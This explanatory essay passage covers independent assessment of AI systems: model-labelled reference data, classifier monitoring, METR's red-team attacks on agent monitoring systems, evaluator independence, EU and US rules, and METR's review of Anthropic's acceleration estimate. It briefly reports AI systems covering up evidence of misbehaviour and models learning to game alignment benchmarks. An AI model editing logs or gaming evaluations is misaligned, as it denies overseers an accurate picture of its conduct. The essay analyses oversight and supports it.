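Reference data can also include labels produced by models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* tested a judge of code quality on 54 code directories. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The reported agreement therefore mostly measures whether one model agrees with another, which the paper describes as a real weakness.

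An assessor in use can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. Operators can look for such gaps by regularly sending the classifier test inputs it should flag. If a working classifier catches 95% of them and its misses are independent, it will miss ten in a row about once in ten trillion tries. The method works only if the test inputs follow the same route through the system as real traffic.

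Testing an assessor with fixed inputs does not show what a determined opponent could get past it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October 2026 it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's system, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. A check that relies on a log is also no use if the system being assessed can edit that log. METR warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure.

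### False alarms, money and access

Each independent check adds false alarms, and each further check adds more of them per additional failure caught. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a failure, and a check catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of good cases. It raises about 62 false alarms for each failure it catches. A second, independent check with the same rates adds nearly 300 false alarms for each additional failure it catches, because the first check has already caught most of the failures.

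Outside reviews also take skilled people a long time. The blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one METR assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, although it used free computing credits for its analysis. Other funders have to cover such costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

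The reviewers' independence depends partly on who pays them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would fail that requirement even if its staff were scrupulous.

Access also creates a security risk, because every outsider with confidential material is another target. METR reported two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later systematically probed the organisation's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

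### The case for an assessor on the inside

An assessor close to the subject system can know things that an independent one cannot. For example, a separate company that sees only Claude's answers could not have built Anthropic's jailbreak probe. Developers likewise know which training runs failed, which data they left out and which tests they chose not to run.

This is a good argument for access, but it does not show that the insider should make the final judgment. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, errors were at least as correlated between probes on models' internal values as between the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25). An operator can use an internal probe for its accuracy and add a rule or another sensor that fails in different ways.

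In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use. The agencies asked banks to have models validated by people who had neither developed nor used them and had no stake in the result. Developers could still do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. The agencies treated independence as a way to get incentives right, and said that reviewers also need competence and enough influence to force changes.

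### What standards and laws require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and where appropriate they must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. The article doesn't require a separate assessor, let alone one from another organisation. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the sensitive uses it lists.

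These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Nonbinding European aviation guidance is closer to the arrangement described here. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to design systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain and their outputs within performance limits, and that alert users when they don't.

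Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit examines an organisation and its practices. It can establish whether the developer checks individual outputs and measures what those checks miss, but it cannot replace the checks.

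Auditors also need criteria. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for developers and auditors that starts with how much protection an application needs, then covers the risks, objectives and criteria, and then the measures the developer has taken. The criteria depend on the use, so a system that screens job applications needs a different assessment from one that inspects car bodies.

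Auditors may lack suitable criteria for assessing the most advanced models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) values outside audits but worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on the benchmark.

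### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One claim in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was specific enough to test. The public version acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

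METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives that version's central estimate of the acceleration as just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

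METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But the review found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

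METR published its own estimate the same day. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny adds that METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The evidence did not show whether the factor was above or below two, so METR's "plausible" seems about right.

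Access to unreleased models made a clear difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump in capability with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend. An evaluator with excellent methods who tested only released models could still have missed the change in pace.

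METR was independent of Anthropic as an organisation and controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it depended on the company for evidence. It worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. If the company's internal scores were wrong, METR's analysis would probably have contained the same error.

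METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could indicate where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

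Earlier reviews had less access and could establish less. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A review of a written argument can still be useful. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR expected the public version to change as a result.

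On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence behind either organisation's view, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.
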